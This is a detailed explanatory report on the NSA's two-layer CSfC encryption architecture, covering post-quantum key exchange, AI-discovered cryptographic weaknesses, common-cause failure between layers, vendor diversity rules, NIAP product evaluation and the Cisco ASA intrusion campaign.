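So far the public evidence supports that bet. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the AI developer's researchers used an unreleased model to find a new way to attack a reduced version of AES. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*, the result speeds up an existing attack on a version of AES-128 with seven rounds, or passes of scrambling. The full AES-128 has ten rounds and AES-256 has 14, so the attack puts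 no system in use at risk. The same project significantly weakened HAWK, a signature method that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was considering as a standard, after about 60 hours of work by the model.

The shared key exchange is the more pressing problem, because cryptographers already know how a large quantum computer would break it. An adversary can record everything that crosses the black network today, including the messages that set up the outer tunnel. With such a computer, the adversary could later work out the outer keys from those messages and decrypt the outer layer. That would expose the inner devices' key-exchange messages, which the same computer could also break, so the second layer would only double the work.

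This strategy is known as "harvest now, decrypt later", and NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) treats it as a reason to change algorithms well before a suitable quantum computer exists. The strategy matters most for data that must stay secret for decades, which includes much classified data.

### Adding a pre-shared key

One defence is to give both devices a secret key in advance, by courier or some other separate route. In 2020 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, published RFC 8784, which describes how to use such a key with IPsec. It extends IKEv2, the protocol that IPsec devices use to authenticate each other and agree on keys.

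The devices compute a shared secret through their usual key exchange. They then feed this secret and the pre-shared key into a one-way function and derive the tunnel's keys from the result. An eavesdropper who later breaks the key exchange still lacks the pre-shared key, which never crossed the network. The pre-shared key should contain at least 256 bits of randomness so that a quantum computer cannot find it by searching.

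The scheme does not protect the first negotiation messages, which leaves a small gap: an attacker who breaks the key exchange can still read the identities and certificates the devices sent each other. In a CSfC system, the inner devices' negotiation messages travel inside the outer tunnel, so a pre-shared key in the outer layer protects them.

The main drawback is the work of handling the keys. If 50 sites all connect directly to each other and each pair has its own key, the customer needs 1,225 keys for one layer and 2,450 for both. Someone has to generate, deliver, replace and destroy them. Using the same keys in both layers would halve the work, but a single theft would then remove the extra protection from both layers.

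MACsec offers a simpler version of this defence. Its devices can use a pre-shared key alone, without a public-key exchange that a quantum computer could break. That key is then the link's only secret, whereas under RFC 8784 someone who steals the pre-shared key must still break the key exchange.

### Replacing the public-key algorithms

CNSA 2.0 is the longer-term answer. It replaces the key exchange and signatures and keeps AES-256.

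| Purpose | CNSA 1.0 | CNSA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting data | AES-256 | AES-256 |
| Agreeing on keys | P-384, or older methods with keys of at least 3,072 bits | ML-KEM-1024 |
| Signatures | P-384, or RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits | ML-DSA-87 |
| Signing software and firmware | Same as other signatures | LMS or XMSS, which use only hash functions, or ML-DSA-87 |
| Hashing (computing checksums) | SHA-384 | SHA-384 or SHA-512 |

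ML-KEM and ML-DSA are NIST standards based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In ML-KEM, a device picks a secret list of small numbers, s, and a list of small random errors, e. It publishes a table of numbers, A, and the result t = As + e, keeping only the remainder after division by 3,329. The errors prevent anyone from solving the equations for s with ordinary algebra, and the best known methods for finding s would take far too long, even on a quantum computer.

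ML-KEM is a key encapsulation mechanism, which works slightly differently from the older key exchange. One device sends its public key. The other uses that key to create a random secret and a sealed version of it, then sends back the sealed version, which only the holder of the private key can open.

With ML-KEM-1024, the public key and the sealed secret are 1,568 bytes each, compared with 96 bytes for a P-384 public value. A 1,568-byte key does not fit in a single packet on most networks. Because IKEv2 can split its own messages only once it has keys to encrypt them, the IETF designed a sequence that runs a conventional exchange first:

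1. The initiating device proposes P-384, followed by ML-KEM-1024 as an additional exchange. It includes its P-384 public value and a random number.
2. The responding device accepts and returns its own P-384 public value and random number. Both compute a first shared secret and derive temporary keys from it.
3. The initiator sends its ML-KEM public key, encrypted under the temporary keys and split across several packets.
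4. The responder creates a second secret and returns the sealed version, also encrypted and split. The initiator opens it.
5. Both devices combine the second secret with key material from the first exchange and derive new keys.
6. Under the new keys, the devices exchange certificates and signatures that cover the earlier messages, which would reveal any tampering. They then derive the keys for the IPsec tunnel.

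An eavesdropper with a quantum computer could undo step 2 and read the messages in steps 3 and 4. The eavesdropper would then have the ML-KEM public key and the sealed secret, but could not open the secret without also breaking ML-KEM.

The devices send the larger messages only when they set up or renew a tunnel. Data packets do not grow, because AES-GCM still encrypts them. The signatures in step 6 resist quantum attack only if the devices also switch to ML-DSA-87, whose signatures are 4,627 bytes long. That change is less urgent for protecting recorded traffic, because a signature forged in the future cannot alter a past conversation.

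### A new algorithm in common

If both layers switch to ML-KEM-1024, they again share an algorithm. AI-assisted research has recently made this more concerning. In November 2026, Anthropic gave cryptographers results that included a new quantum attack on the kind of lattice problem behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

The attack is far from practical. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, using it against the actual standards would take vastly more computation than earlier attacks that were already impractical. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, concludes that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography. They do show that the security of these methods would grow more slowly with key size than researchers had believed, at least against quantum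 computers. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, quotes Anthropic as being "somewhat less confident in the math behind the two standards over the long run".

CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, though it is unclear whether that will make the standards easier to break. CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum algorithms and choosing the highest security level an application can support. For ML-KEM, the highest level is the one in CNSA 2.0. CIRG also encourages combining methods that rely on different mathematics.

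The IKEv2 sequence above is one such combination. An attacker with an ordinary computer has to break both P-384 and ML-KEM. P-384 adds no protection against a large quantum computer, so it would be better to combine ML-KEM with a pre-shared key. The next table shows how many layers would still protect recorded data in different configurations, assuming that the pre-shared keys remain secret and the products have no other flaws.

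| Key exchange in the two layers | Attacker can break P-384 | Attacker can break P-384 and ML-KEM | Attacker can break AES-256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-384 in both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P-384 in one, P-384 with ML-KEM in the other | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| P-384 with ML-KEM in both | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| P-384 with ML-KEM in one, P-384 with a pre-shared key in the other | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| P-384 with a pre-shared key in both | 2 | 2 | 0 |

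Upgrading one layer is enough to keep the contents secret from an attacker who can break only P-384. But the upgraded layer is then the only one protecting the data from that attacker, and a flaw in that product would expose it. The fourth configuration avoids relying on ML-KEM alone while requiring pre-shared keys for only one layer, though like the other options it does not help if AES fails.

### What is compulsory, and when

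CNSA 2.0 is still optional in the March 2026 mobile and campus wireless packages, so both layers can use P-384.

CNSS Policy 15 sets firmer dates for national security systems as a whole. The NSA announced on 1 October 2026 that all new commercial systems must be "capable of supporting" quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027. By 2030, agencies are to phase out older systems that cannot support them. Otto writes that new acquisitions "must use" these algorithms from 1 January, but the NSA's wording, read literally, requires only that new systems be able to support them. It leaves open whether customers must use the algorithms from the start.

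Many gateways may need only new software, since the new algorithms can often run on existing hardware. The code that checks a device's firmware at startup is harder to change, because makers may build its algorithm into the chip. On 2 December 2026, the NSA (2026) warned that equipment bought without quantum-resistant protection for its firmware might later need replacing, and advised owners and vendors of national security systems to speed up the transition immediately.

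### The December 2026 statement

The NSA also had a newer reason for its advice of 2 December. AI companies had told the government of discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, another AI developer, confirming that the two companies had made those discoveries.

| Question | What the companies disclosed |
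|---|---|
| Who found the weaknesses, and how? | Researchers at each company separately, while testing unreleased models "in recent months". The companies withhold their methods and the exact dates. |
| Which algorithms do they affect? | "Some of the cryptography that protects the internet". The statement names no algorithm or key size. |
| Are they software bugs? | No. They are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. |
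| Do they affect NIST's post-quantum standards? | No. Those standards rely on different mathematics. |
| Are they the same as the lattice results? | No, the two are unrelated. |
| What would an attack cost, and would it need a quantum computer? | Not disclosed. The companies say only that there is no immediate threat to the public. |
| Did both companies find the same weaknesses? | Not disclosed. |

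The discoveries probably concern public-key methods. The companies support a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which replaces key exchanges and signatures but leaves AES in place, so the move would not fix a weakness in AES. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post by Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare. Prince said his company had been briefed, and he told readers what to assume about "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography". Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has confirmed this.

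In a joint statement with two other government bodies, the NSA (2026) said that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. This does not rule out an expensive attack on a few valuable targets, and links that carry classified data are among the most valuable. Both companies had planned to finish changing their own systems in several years' time, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems.

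If the weaknesses extend to P-384, a CSfC system that uses it alone for key exchange in both layers has the common-cause failure described above, and an adversary might not need a quantum computer to exploit it. ML-KEM or a pre-shared key would protect new traffic, but not traffic an adversary has already recorded.

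## What makes two layers independent

Two layers fail independently if the chance that one fails is the same whether or not the other has failed. The chance that both fail is then the product of their separate chances. If the failures are linked, multiplying gives a wrong answer, usually too low.

Using different products removes some causes of joint failure, such as a shared programming error, but does not guarantee independence. Two gateways from different makers, with no code in common, will still fail together if an administrator gives both the same weak password. Identical products can also fail independently. Two power supplies of the same model, for example, may well wear out at unrelated times.

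In 2012, the NSA chose its product rules partly so that new flaws would "usually affect only one of the two layers". Its *CSfC Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* similarly say that diversity makes a single vulnerability less likely to expose protected information. Neither statement gives a probability.

### What a small overlap costs

Suppose, for illustration, that each layer has a 5 percent chance of failing in a given year, meaning that an attacker could get through it. If the layers are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent.

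Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures have causes that affect both layers. Each layer's 5 percent then consists of 0.5 percent from common causes and 4.5 percent from its own. The chance of a double failure has two parts:

- A common cause defeats both layers: 0.5 percent.
- Separate causes happen to defeat both: 0.045 × 0.045, or about 0.2 percent.

The total is about 0.7 percent, nearly three times the figure for independent layers. Engineers who assess nuclear plants use the same calculation, called the beta-factor model. If p is each layer's chance of failure and β is the share of failures common to both, the chance that both fail is roughly βp + ((1 − β)p)².

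| Share of failures common to both layers | Chance that both fail in a year | Improvement over a single layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 20 times |
| 1% | 0.30% | 17 times |
| 10% | 0.70% | 7 times |
| 50% | 2.6% | 2 times |
| All | 5% | None |

Common causes also limit how much better products can help. In the 10 percent case, halving each layer's own failures reduces the chance that both layers fail only from 0.70 to 0.55 percent, and eliminating them would still leave 0.5 percent. The overlap should also affect how a customer reacts to a breach, because if one layer has failed, the chance that the other fails in the same year is about 14 percent rather than 5 percent.

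Outsiders cannot replace these invented numbers with real ones, because they cannot see the NSA's risk assessments.

### The diversity rules in 2012 and 2026

Besides its rules on vendors, hardware and operating systems, the 2012 package included advice on cryptographic libraries, which are ready-made code for encryption and related tasks that many products can share.

By 2026, the programme had a general rule that customers could achieve independence by using either products from two manufacturers or an approved pair from one.

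| Feature | 2012 multi-site package | 2026 general rule, two manufacturers | 2026 general rule, one manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Must differ, and neither may be a subsidiary of the other | Different | Same, if the NSA approves |
| Operating system | Must differ; two versions of one system do not count | No evidence required | Code bases must be "significantly different" |
| Cryptographic library | Should differ, if the customer can find out | No evidence required | Manufacturer documents similarities and differences |
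| Physical hardware | Separate devices | No evidence required | Manufacturer documents similarities and differences in cryptographic hardware |
| Development teams | No rule | No evidence required | Manufacturer documents similarities and differences |

In 2026, each capability package has its own requirements for selecting products, which apply alongside the general rule. The multi-site design still has separate inner and outer devices.

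Despite its title, "Hardware Platform Diversity", the 2012 hardware rule required only that the inner and outer devices run on separate equipment, which could be of the same design and contain the same chips.

The rule on manufacturers has a gap too. It barred one vendor from being a subsidiary of the other but did not mention two vendors with the same parent. This matters now because Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns Aruba, completed its purchase of Juniper in July 2025, and both brands make VPN gateways for CSfC. Their existing products were developed separately, but a common owner has reasons to merge teams and code over time.

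Customers also have fewer manufacturers to choose from than before. The NSA's *Components List*, as archived in December 2020, had IPsec gateways from 11 vendors. The NSA's *CSfC Components List*, in a copy from June 2026, had them from five: Aruba, Cisco, Juniper, Palo Alto Networks and Persistent Systems. The number of possible vendor pairs therefore fell from 55 to ten. With fewer pairs, more customers share each one, so an adversary gains more by preparing an attack on it.

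The choice of certificate authorities is even narrower. The 2012 package advised using different vendors for the two layers' authorities, but by June 2026 the list had only one vendor, Information Security Corporation. The package also allowed the inner layer to use an authority already running on the customer's classified network, so a customer could still follow the advice if that authority came from another vendor.

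### One manufacturer for both layers

According to Curtiss-Wright's *Leveraging Secure Commercial Routing Technology to Protect Data-in-motion*, the NSA later relaxed its original two-vendor rule. The change was in force by December 2020, and a manufacturer can now supply both layers if it shows that the two products' code and cryptographic implementations are independent enough.

The manufacturer must document the similarities and differences between the products' cryptographic hardware, software code bases (including the operating systems), cryptographic libraries and development teams. It must also explain how it keeps supply-chain risk no higher than it would be with two vendors. The NSA then decides whether the documentation is sufficient.

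In December 2020, the NSA listed approvals for Cisco under the mobile and multi-site packages and for Samsung under the stored-data package. The June 2026 list named only two pairs of encryption layers, both for stored data. One pair was the hardware and software encryption in Curtiss-Wright's DTS1 storage device. The other was the built-in encryption on Samsung Galaxy devices running Android 13 and Samsung's separate file encryption. The list no longer named Cisco, but it referred readers to the programme office for approval letters, so Cisco's approvals may still be valid.

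The best argument for the exception is that it involves examining the likely causes of a shared flaw. Two manufacturers may use the same open-source library without knowing it, and the NSA conceded in 2012 that customers could not always find out which library a device used. A single manufacturer, however, can inspect both products' source code and parts lists. The exception also gives customers more options in a small market, and the manufacturer can test that its two products work together.

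The argument against using one manufacturer for both layers is that a company's products share much more than code. An intruder in the manufacturer's network, or a dishonest employee, might reach the source code of both products or the keys that sign their software updates. Engineers also move between teams and take their habits with them. The manufacturer writes the evidence about its own products and has sales at stake. The NSA's published description mentions a review of documents but no inspection of source code.

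An approval can also go out of date. The June 2026 list ties each approval to particular versions. Samsung's approval covers version 1.5 of its file encryption, but the list also includes version 1.6.0. A manufacturer that replaces two libraries with one to save money could remove the independence that the NSA approved.

A carefully reviewed pair of products from one manufacturer may well be less likely to share accidental flaws than an unreviewed pair from two. Using two manufacturers protects better against someone who infiltrates a supplier, because that person would have to infiltrate both. The NSA could get both benefits by requiring the same documentation for pairs from different manufacturers, but competitors would have to disclose their designs to the agency, and someone would have to compare them.

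### Testing whether separate teams make separate mistakes

Engineers tried to make software fail independently long before CSfC. In multiversion programming, separate teams write their own versions of the same program, and a system runs several versions and compares their answers. Supporters of the method often assumed that the versions would fail independently.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, without working together. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and checked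 the answers against a reference program.

Most of the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 gave the right answer on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. But two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with only about 130 expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed together.

CSfC has two layers, so the most useful figure is how often a pair of versions failed together, which follows from the published counts:

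| | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| One version, on average | About 700 |
| Two versions together, on average | About 13 |
| Two versions together, if failures were independent | About 0.4 |

Adding a second version made failure about 50 times less likely, but if the versions had failed independently, it would have been almost 2,000 times less likely. The experiment therefore supports using diverse products, but it is evidence against multiplying their failure rates to estimate the chance that both fail.

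Some of the shared failures happened because programmers made the same mistake. In a later analysis with Susan Brilliant, Knight and Leveson found that different mistakes could also cause failures on the same inputs, because some cases were harder to handle correctly.

The experiment is only a rough guide to network security. The programmers were students working on a small problem, and the inputs were random. An attacker looks for the rare input that causes a failure and can use it repeatedly.

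### Why difficulty creates dependence

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published a mathematical explanation in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985), shortly before Knight and Leveson's paper appeared. They considered the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a particular input, which they treated as that input's difficulty. Even if two teams never communicate, the chance that both their versions fail is

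(average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty.

The variance measures how much difficulty differs from input to input. It is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so in any realistic case two versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (1989). They allowed teams to use different methods, which may make different inputs difficult. In their model, the chance of a joint failure is

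(average difficulty for A × average difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties.

The covariance is positive if A and B tend to fail on the same inputs and negative if one tends to succeed where the other fails. If it is negative, two versions are less likely to fail together than independent ones.

These models need one change to apply to CSfC. The inner and outer devices process different messages, so an attacker can use a different flaw against each, but both layers face the same attacker. The table below therefore uses difficult years instead of difficult inputs, again with invented numbers. Each layer has a 1 percent chance of failing in a routine year and a 41 percent chance in a year when a highly capable adversary targets it.

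| Situation | Each layer fails, on average | Both fail, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Every year is the same | 5% | 0.25% |
| One year in ten, a capable adversary targets both layers | 5% | 1.7% |
| One year in ten, a specialist targets the outer layer; in another, a different specialist targets the inner layer | 5% | 0.09% |

In the second situation, the chance of a double failure is almost seven times what it would be if the failures were independent, even if the products share no code, chips or staff. The adversary's skill links the failures, and no rule about products can remove that link. AI tools that make flaws easier to find could have a similar effect if they work against both products.

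A good choice of products might achieve the third situation. Two IPsec gateways both have to interpret complicated key-exchange messages and certificates, so their programmers are likely to struggle with the same tasks. An IPsec gateway and a MACsec switch have less in common, and an adversary may need different expertise to attack each. This argument can't be used to calculate the covariance for real products, but it is a reason to look for differences in what the products do as well as in who made them.

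### How often operating systems share flaws

Public records of real flaws offer more encouraging evidence. In *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance* (2011), Miguel Garcia, Alysson Bessani and colleagues counted the flaws that affected more than one of 11 operating systems, using about 15 years of entries from the US National Vulnerability Database.

Garcia and colleagues set aside flaws in added applications and flaws that an attacker could not exploit remotely. More than half of the 55 possible pairs of the 11 systems shared at most one of the remaining flaws. Closely related systems, such as successive versions of Windows, shared many more. This supports the NSA's decision in 2012 that two versions of one operating system do not provide enough diversity.

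Jin Han, Debin Gao and Robert Deng reached a similar result for applications in *On the Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2009). They studied flaws published in 2007 and found that most competing products either did not share a flaw or could not be attacked with the same code.

These studies count cases where the same flaw appears in two products. Knight and Leveson counted cases where two programs failed on the same input, even when the causes differed, which is one explanation for their less favourable result. The database studies also miss flaws that nobody has reported, or that researchers found in one product but didn't look for in others. They support the claim that one flaw will seldom defeat both layers, but they don't cover an adversary who has a separate flaw for each layer.

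Manufacturers of network equipment often build their own operating systems on Linux, so two systems with different names can share much of their underlying code.

### Hard cases for the rules

Suppose both gateways use the same open-source library to read certificates, and the library has a flaw that lets an attacker take control. The attacker breaks into the outer gateway, then uses the same flaw against the inner gateway from the gray network. The inner gateway is still harder to reach, but the attacker does not need to find another flaw.

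The 2012 advice to use different libraries helps in this case only if customers can find out which libraries the products contain. The single-manufacturer review should catch the problem because the manufacturer has to document the libraries, but the general rule for two manufacturers does not catch it. Products from a single manufacturer are therefore better checked on this point, even though using them sounds riskier.

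Two gateways may contain the same network processor, or processors with the same flawed random number generator, which could make both layers' keys predictable. The 2012 rule requiring separate hardware does not prevent this, because each device can have its own copy of the faulty chip. Only the single-manufacturer review covers cryptographic hardware, and even that review might not cover a general-purpose processor.

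Two layers from different manufacturers can still depend on the same hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one computer. According to the December 2020 list, gateways from Aruba, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks could all run on VMware's ESXi hypervisor. If a customer ran an Aruba gateway on one ESXi server and a Cisco gateway on another, the layers would have different manufacturers, operating systems and physical machines, but a flaw in ESXi could affect both. The 2012 operating-system rule covers software that performs critical security functions. A strict reading would include the hypervisor, but the rule does not mention it.

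The same list includes PacStar hardware running Cisco's virtual firewall, ASAv. A customer could pair it with one of Cisco's own ASA firewalls and appear to have two vendors, though both devices would run Cisco's software. The 2012 operating-system rule would correctly reject this pair.

An integrator who configures both layers might copy the same mistaken setting to both devices or keep both sets of administrator passwords on one laptop. None of the product rules prevents this. The 2012 package required separate administration computers and certificate authorities for the two layers, partly so that malicious software on one machine could not reach both layers. But its design for central management allowed one group of administrators to run the devices at every site. Testing and audits may reveal a shared mistake. A customer that wants more independence can have someone else configure one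 of the layers, though this takes more coordination.

If the IPsec standards contained a design error, every product that followed them correctly would have it, even if the products came from different manufacturers and used different libraries and chips. The 2012 design used IPsec in both layers, so it had no protection against such an error. Combining IPsec with MACsec or TLS protects against an error in only one of the standards, but the current multi-site and mobile packages do not require this combination. Layers that use different protocols may still share algorithms.

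### Why timing matters

The calculations so far count two failures in the same year as a double failure. But an attacker who has to pass through both layers at once needs both flaws to be open at the same time.

Suppose each layer's flaw is open for 14 days before the customer installs a fix, and flaws appear at random times. If both layers have a flaw in the same year, the chance that the two periods overlap is about 28 in 365, or 8 percent. Independent layers have a 0.25 percent chance of both failing in a year, so the chance that both are open at the same time is about 8 percent of that, or 0.02 percent.

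This reduction does not apply to common-cause failures. A flaw in a shared library opens both layers at the same time, and both stay open until the customer fixes one of them. In the earlier example, a tenth of failures were common to both layers, and these account for about 97 percent of the cases in which both layers are open at once. Independence therefore matters even more when customers install fixes quickly.

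An attacker who can keep a foothold does not need both devices to have unfixed flaws at the same time. Suppose an attacker breaks into the outer device in March and installs hidden software. The customer fixes the flaw two weeks later, but the fix does not remove the software. When a flaw in the inner device becomes known in September, the attacker is already on the gray network and can exploit that flaw immediately.

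With the same 5 percent annual failure rate for the inner layer, the intruder's chance of getting an opening grows with time:

| How long the intruder keeps control of the outer device | Chance that the inner layer fails in that time |
|---|---|
| 90 days | 1.3% |
| 1 year | 5% |
| 5 years | 23% |
| 10 years | 40% |

The order in which the flaws appear matters, because an intruder gains nothing from a flaw in the inner device if the customer fixes it before the intruder reaches the gray network.

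An adversary who records traffic can decrypt it later if both devices were generating predictable keys when the data crossed the network, even if nobody knew about either flaw at the time. Suppose both devices generated such keys in March, each because of its own flaw. Researchers discover the outer device's flaw in June and the inner device's in November, and the customer fixes each within a day. An adversary who recorded the March traffic can still decrypt it in November.

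Customers can limit how long an intruder controls the outer device by regularly erasing it and reinstalling its software from a trusted copy. If they do this every 90 days and it removes the intruder each time, the intruder has at most 90 days to wait for an opening in the inner layer before having to break in again. Reinstalling may not remove malicious code hidden in the device's firmware.

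## How commercial products are evaluated, and how they have failed

An independent laboratory evaluates every product before it can go into either layer. The evaluations follow the Common Criteria, an international standard for stating what a security product should do and testing whether it does. In the United States, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the NSA runs, oversees the laboratories, checks their results and issues certificates. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2025), CNSS Policy 11 requires all commercial IT products bought for national security systems, not only those used in CSfC, to comply with NIAP's requirements. Rolf's *US NIAP Overview* (2025), a presentation by NIAP's director, counts more than 250 products in over 1,000 configurations.

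### One gateway's route to the list

One of the IPsec gateways on the Components List is Cisco's C8500-20X6C, a router in the Catalyst 8500 series. Lightship Security, a testing laboratory, evaluated it with version 17.15 of its operating system, and its certificate dates from 29 August 2025. The route for a gateway like this has six steps:

1. NIAP approves a protection profile, which sets the requirements and tests for one class of product. A VPN gateway has to meet two documents. The network-device profile covers what any router or firewall needs, such as secure logins, logs and updates, and the *PP-Module for VPN Gateways* adds requirements for devices that end an IPsec tunnel at the edge of a private network.
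2. The vendor writes a security target, which describes how the product meets each requirement and which of the profile's options it supports.
3. The laboratory tests the product against the security target.
4. NIAP reviews the results, issues a certificate and adds the product to its Product Compliant List.
5. The vendor completes an NSA questionnaire and signs an agreement with the agency, promising to fix vulnerabilities in a timely fashion.
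6. The NSA decides whether to put the product on the Components List.

CSfC has stricter requirements than NIAP for the options in step 2. For example, a profile might let a vendor choose among several key sizes, but a CSfC system needs those in the CNSA suite. The NSA calls its compulsory choices "selections". A product without them can still get a NIAP certificate, but it cannot go on the Components List. The NSA therefore asks vendors to contact it before they hire a laboratory.

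In its final decision, the NSA also considers the vendor's supply chain, any foreign ownership or influence, and the vendor's past willingness to fix vulnerabilities, none of which the laboratory tests. It can reject a certified product on these grounds.

A NIAP evaluation may take less than 90 days and must not exceed 180, according to the NSA. Evaluations in other countries, which NIAP can accept if they use a profile it has approved, may take longer. The 180-day limit reduces the risk that a product is out of date by the time it is certified, but it also restricts how thoroughly a laboratory can examine the product.

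NIAP tightened its entry rules in February 2025. *Understanding the Update to NIAP Policy Letter #12*, by the testing laboratory atsec, explains that an evaluation must now cover a product's core functionality, the main purpose for which the vendor markets it. Presumably, a vendor can no longer sell a device as a VPN gateway and have only its general network functions evaluated.

### What the laboratory tests

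The Network Device international Technical Community (ND iTC), whose members come from industry, government, testing laboratories and universities, writes the tests for network devices. ND iTC (2025) released version 4.0 of the tests on 25 November. Every IPsec gateway on the list received its certificate before then, after passing an earlier version.

For each requirement, the evaluator may have to read the vendor's description, check the administrator's manual and test the device. The product normally fails the whole evaluation unless the evaluator successfully completes every one of these activities.

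In the logging tests, for example, the evaluator opens and closes an encrypted channel with each protocol in the security target and checks that the device records both events. If the device rejects a certificate, it has to log which certificate it rejected and why, such as expiration or an invalid signature. A message that only reports a problem with the certificate is not enough.

The evaluator also checks that the cryptographic algorithms give the right results. The vendor must supply an analysis of the randomness used to generate the device's keys. This requirement makes predictable keys less likely, but it relies partly on the vendor's own account.

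To search for known vulnerabilities, the evaluator uses the vendor's list of the device's processors, operating system, libraries and other major components, with their names and versions. The evaluator looks these up in eight public sources, including the US National Vulnerability Database, and checks whether the component makers have released security patches. The evaluator must consider every known flaw that an attacker could exploit remotely, even in functions outside the security target.

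These lists could also help the NSA find out when two vendors' gateways use the same library. The library should appear in the laboratories' records for both products, and the NSA could compare those records without asking competitors to disclose their designs to each other.

| Question about the device | Does the laboratory have to check? |
|---|---|
| Does it perform the functions in its security target? | Yes |
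| Do its algorithms work correctly? | Yes |
| Does it contain publicly known flaws? | Yes |
| Which network ports does it leave open? | Yes |
| Does it handle large numbers of malformed messages safely? | No, but ND iTC recommends this test, called fuzz testing |
| Does its source code contain unknown flaws? | No |
| Could it resist a highly capable attacker? | No |

The last row follows from the kind of attacker the tests assume. The evaluator has to show that the product resists an attacker with "Basic" potential, which means limited skill, time and equipment. If the evaluator finds a flaw that only a stronger attacker could exploit, the vendor may be able to leave it unfixed if the evaluator and the certification body agree. The flaw then appears in a confidential report but not in the public one.

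An adversary trying to read classified traffic is likely to be a foreign intelligence service, so this standard is low for CSfC. The NSA also analyzes "appropriate products" for vulnerabilities itself and may find more than the laboratories do. It does not publish which products it has examined or what it found.

Laboratories don't have to test every model. If several models run the same software and their differences don't affect the security functions, the evaluator can test one and apply the results to the others. A single Palo Alto Networks entry covers 40 models, from small office firewalls to virtual machines.

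### What happens when a product changes

A certificate applies to a particular version of a product, but vendors release patches often. If every patch needed a new evaluation, customers could wait up to six months for an urgent fix. NIAP therefore lets vendors keep a certificate by submitting a report on what they changed and how it affects security.

Cisco's router went through this process less than four months after certification. On 10 December 2025, CCEVS, NIAP's evaluation and validation scheme, received a report covering new features, bug fixes and patches for known vulnerabilities. The changes counted as minor because they did not affect the security functions the laboratory had evaluated. The process is quick, but even a small change can introduce a flaw.

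A product can also become less secure without changing, because attackers learn new methods. IPA, the agency that runs Japan's certification scheme, describes a separate procedure for this in its guide *JISEC-Assurance Continuity*. In this procedure, called re-assessment, the evaluator checks whether the unchanged product still resists current attacks.

The laboratory must search for new vulnerabilities within the 30 days before NIAP lists a product. According to atsec, if the vendor cannot fix a serious flaw in time, the laboratory submits a plan and a deadline for fixing it. NIAP makes some exceptions for flaws that can only interrupt service, unless the US government has recorded attacks that use them.

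NIAP reviews a certificate after two years and archives the product when the maintenance period ends, according to Apple's *Common Criteria (CC) certification status information*. Some certificates last longer. CCEVS's *Assurance Continuity Maintenance Report for Information Security Corporation CertAgent/Dhuma v8.0* (2025) accompanied an extension for a certificate authority, and a set of Juniper gateways certified in October 2023 was still on the Components List more than two and a half years later. NIAP has also issued new rules on how long certificates last, according to a recent announcement by Corsec, a certification consultancy.

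The NSA moves products removed from the Components List to its *Archived Components List*. Customers cannot use archived products in new registrations, and existing systems have two years from the removal date to replace them. Customers must replace them sooner if they renew or change their registration, or if a security risk requires it. The archive does not give reasons for removals, so a listing is not evidence that a product had a serious flaw.

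Sometimes the evaluated version is not the one a customer should use. Laboratories tested Cisco's virtual ASA gateway on version 7.0 of VMware's ESXi, but the NSA tells customers to run it on version 8.0 and ask for permission to deviate from the evaluated configuration.

The current list has IPsec gateways from seven vendors, up from five in the June 2026 copy. The addition of SonicWall and Berryville Holdings raises the number of possible vendor pairs from 10 to 21. The list also has certificate authorities from three vendors instead of one, so customers can now use a different listed vendor for each layer's certificate authority.

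### The Cisco ASA campaign

On 25 September 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered civilian agencies to find all their Cisco ASA firewalls and check the internet-facing ones for intruders by the end of the next day. Many organisations also use these firewalls as VPN gateways. Attackers could combine two flaws to take full control of a device without a valid login. On some older models they had also changed the code that runs at startup, which let them keep control through restarts and software updates.

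Cisco had been helping government bodies investigate since May, so the attackers had at least four months before a fix was available. CISA assessed that the attackers had been able to alter the startup code since at least 2024. The fix did not always end their access. In April 2026, CISA described a hidden program on a federal agency's Firepower device, a newer Cisco model running ASA software. The attackers had installed it before the agency patched the device in September 2025, and they used it to return in March 2026.

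Cisco confirmed break-ins on several ASA 5500-X models running software versions 9.12 and 9.14. Three of those models, running version 9.12, were on the Components List until 26 July 2023. The NSA's two-year rule gave existing customers until 26 July 2025 to replace them, so a CSfC customer could still have been using one with the agency's permission when Cisco began its investigation. The same flaws existed in newer software, including version 9.20, which NIAP had certified on several models by January 2025.

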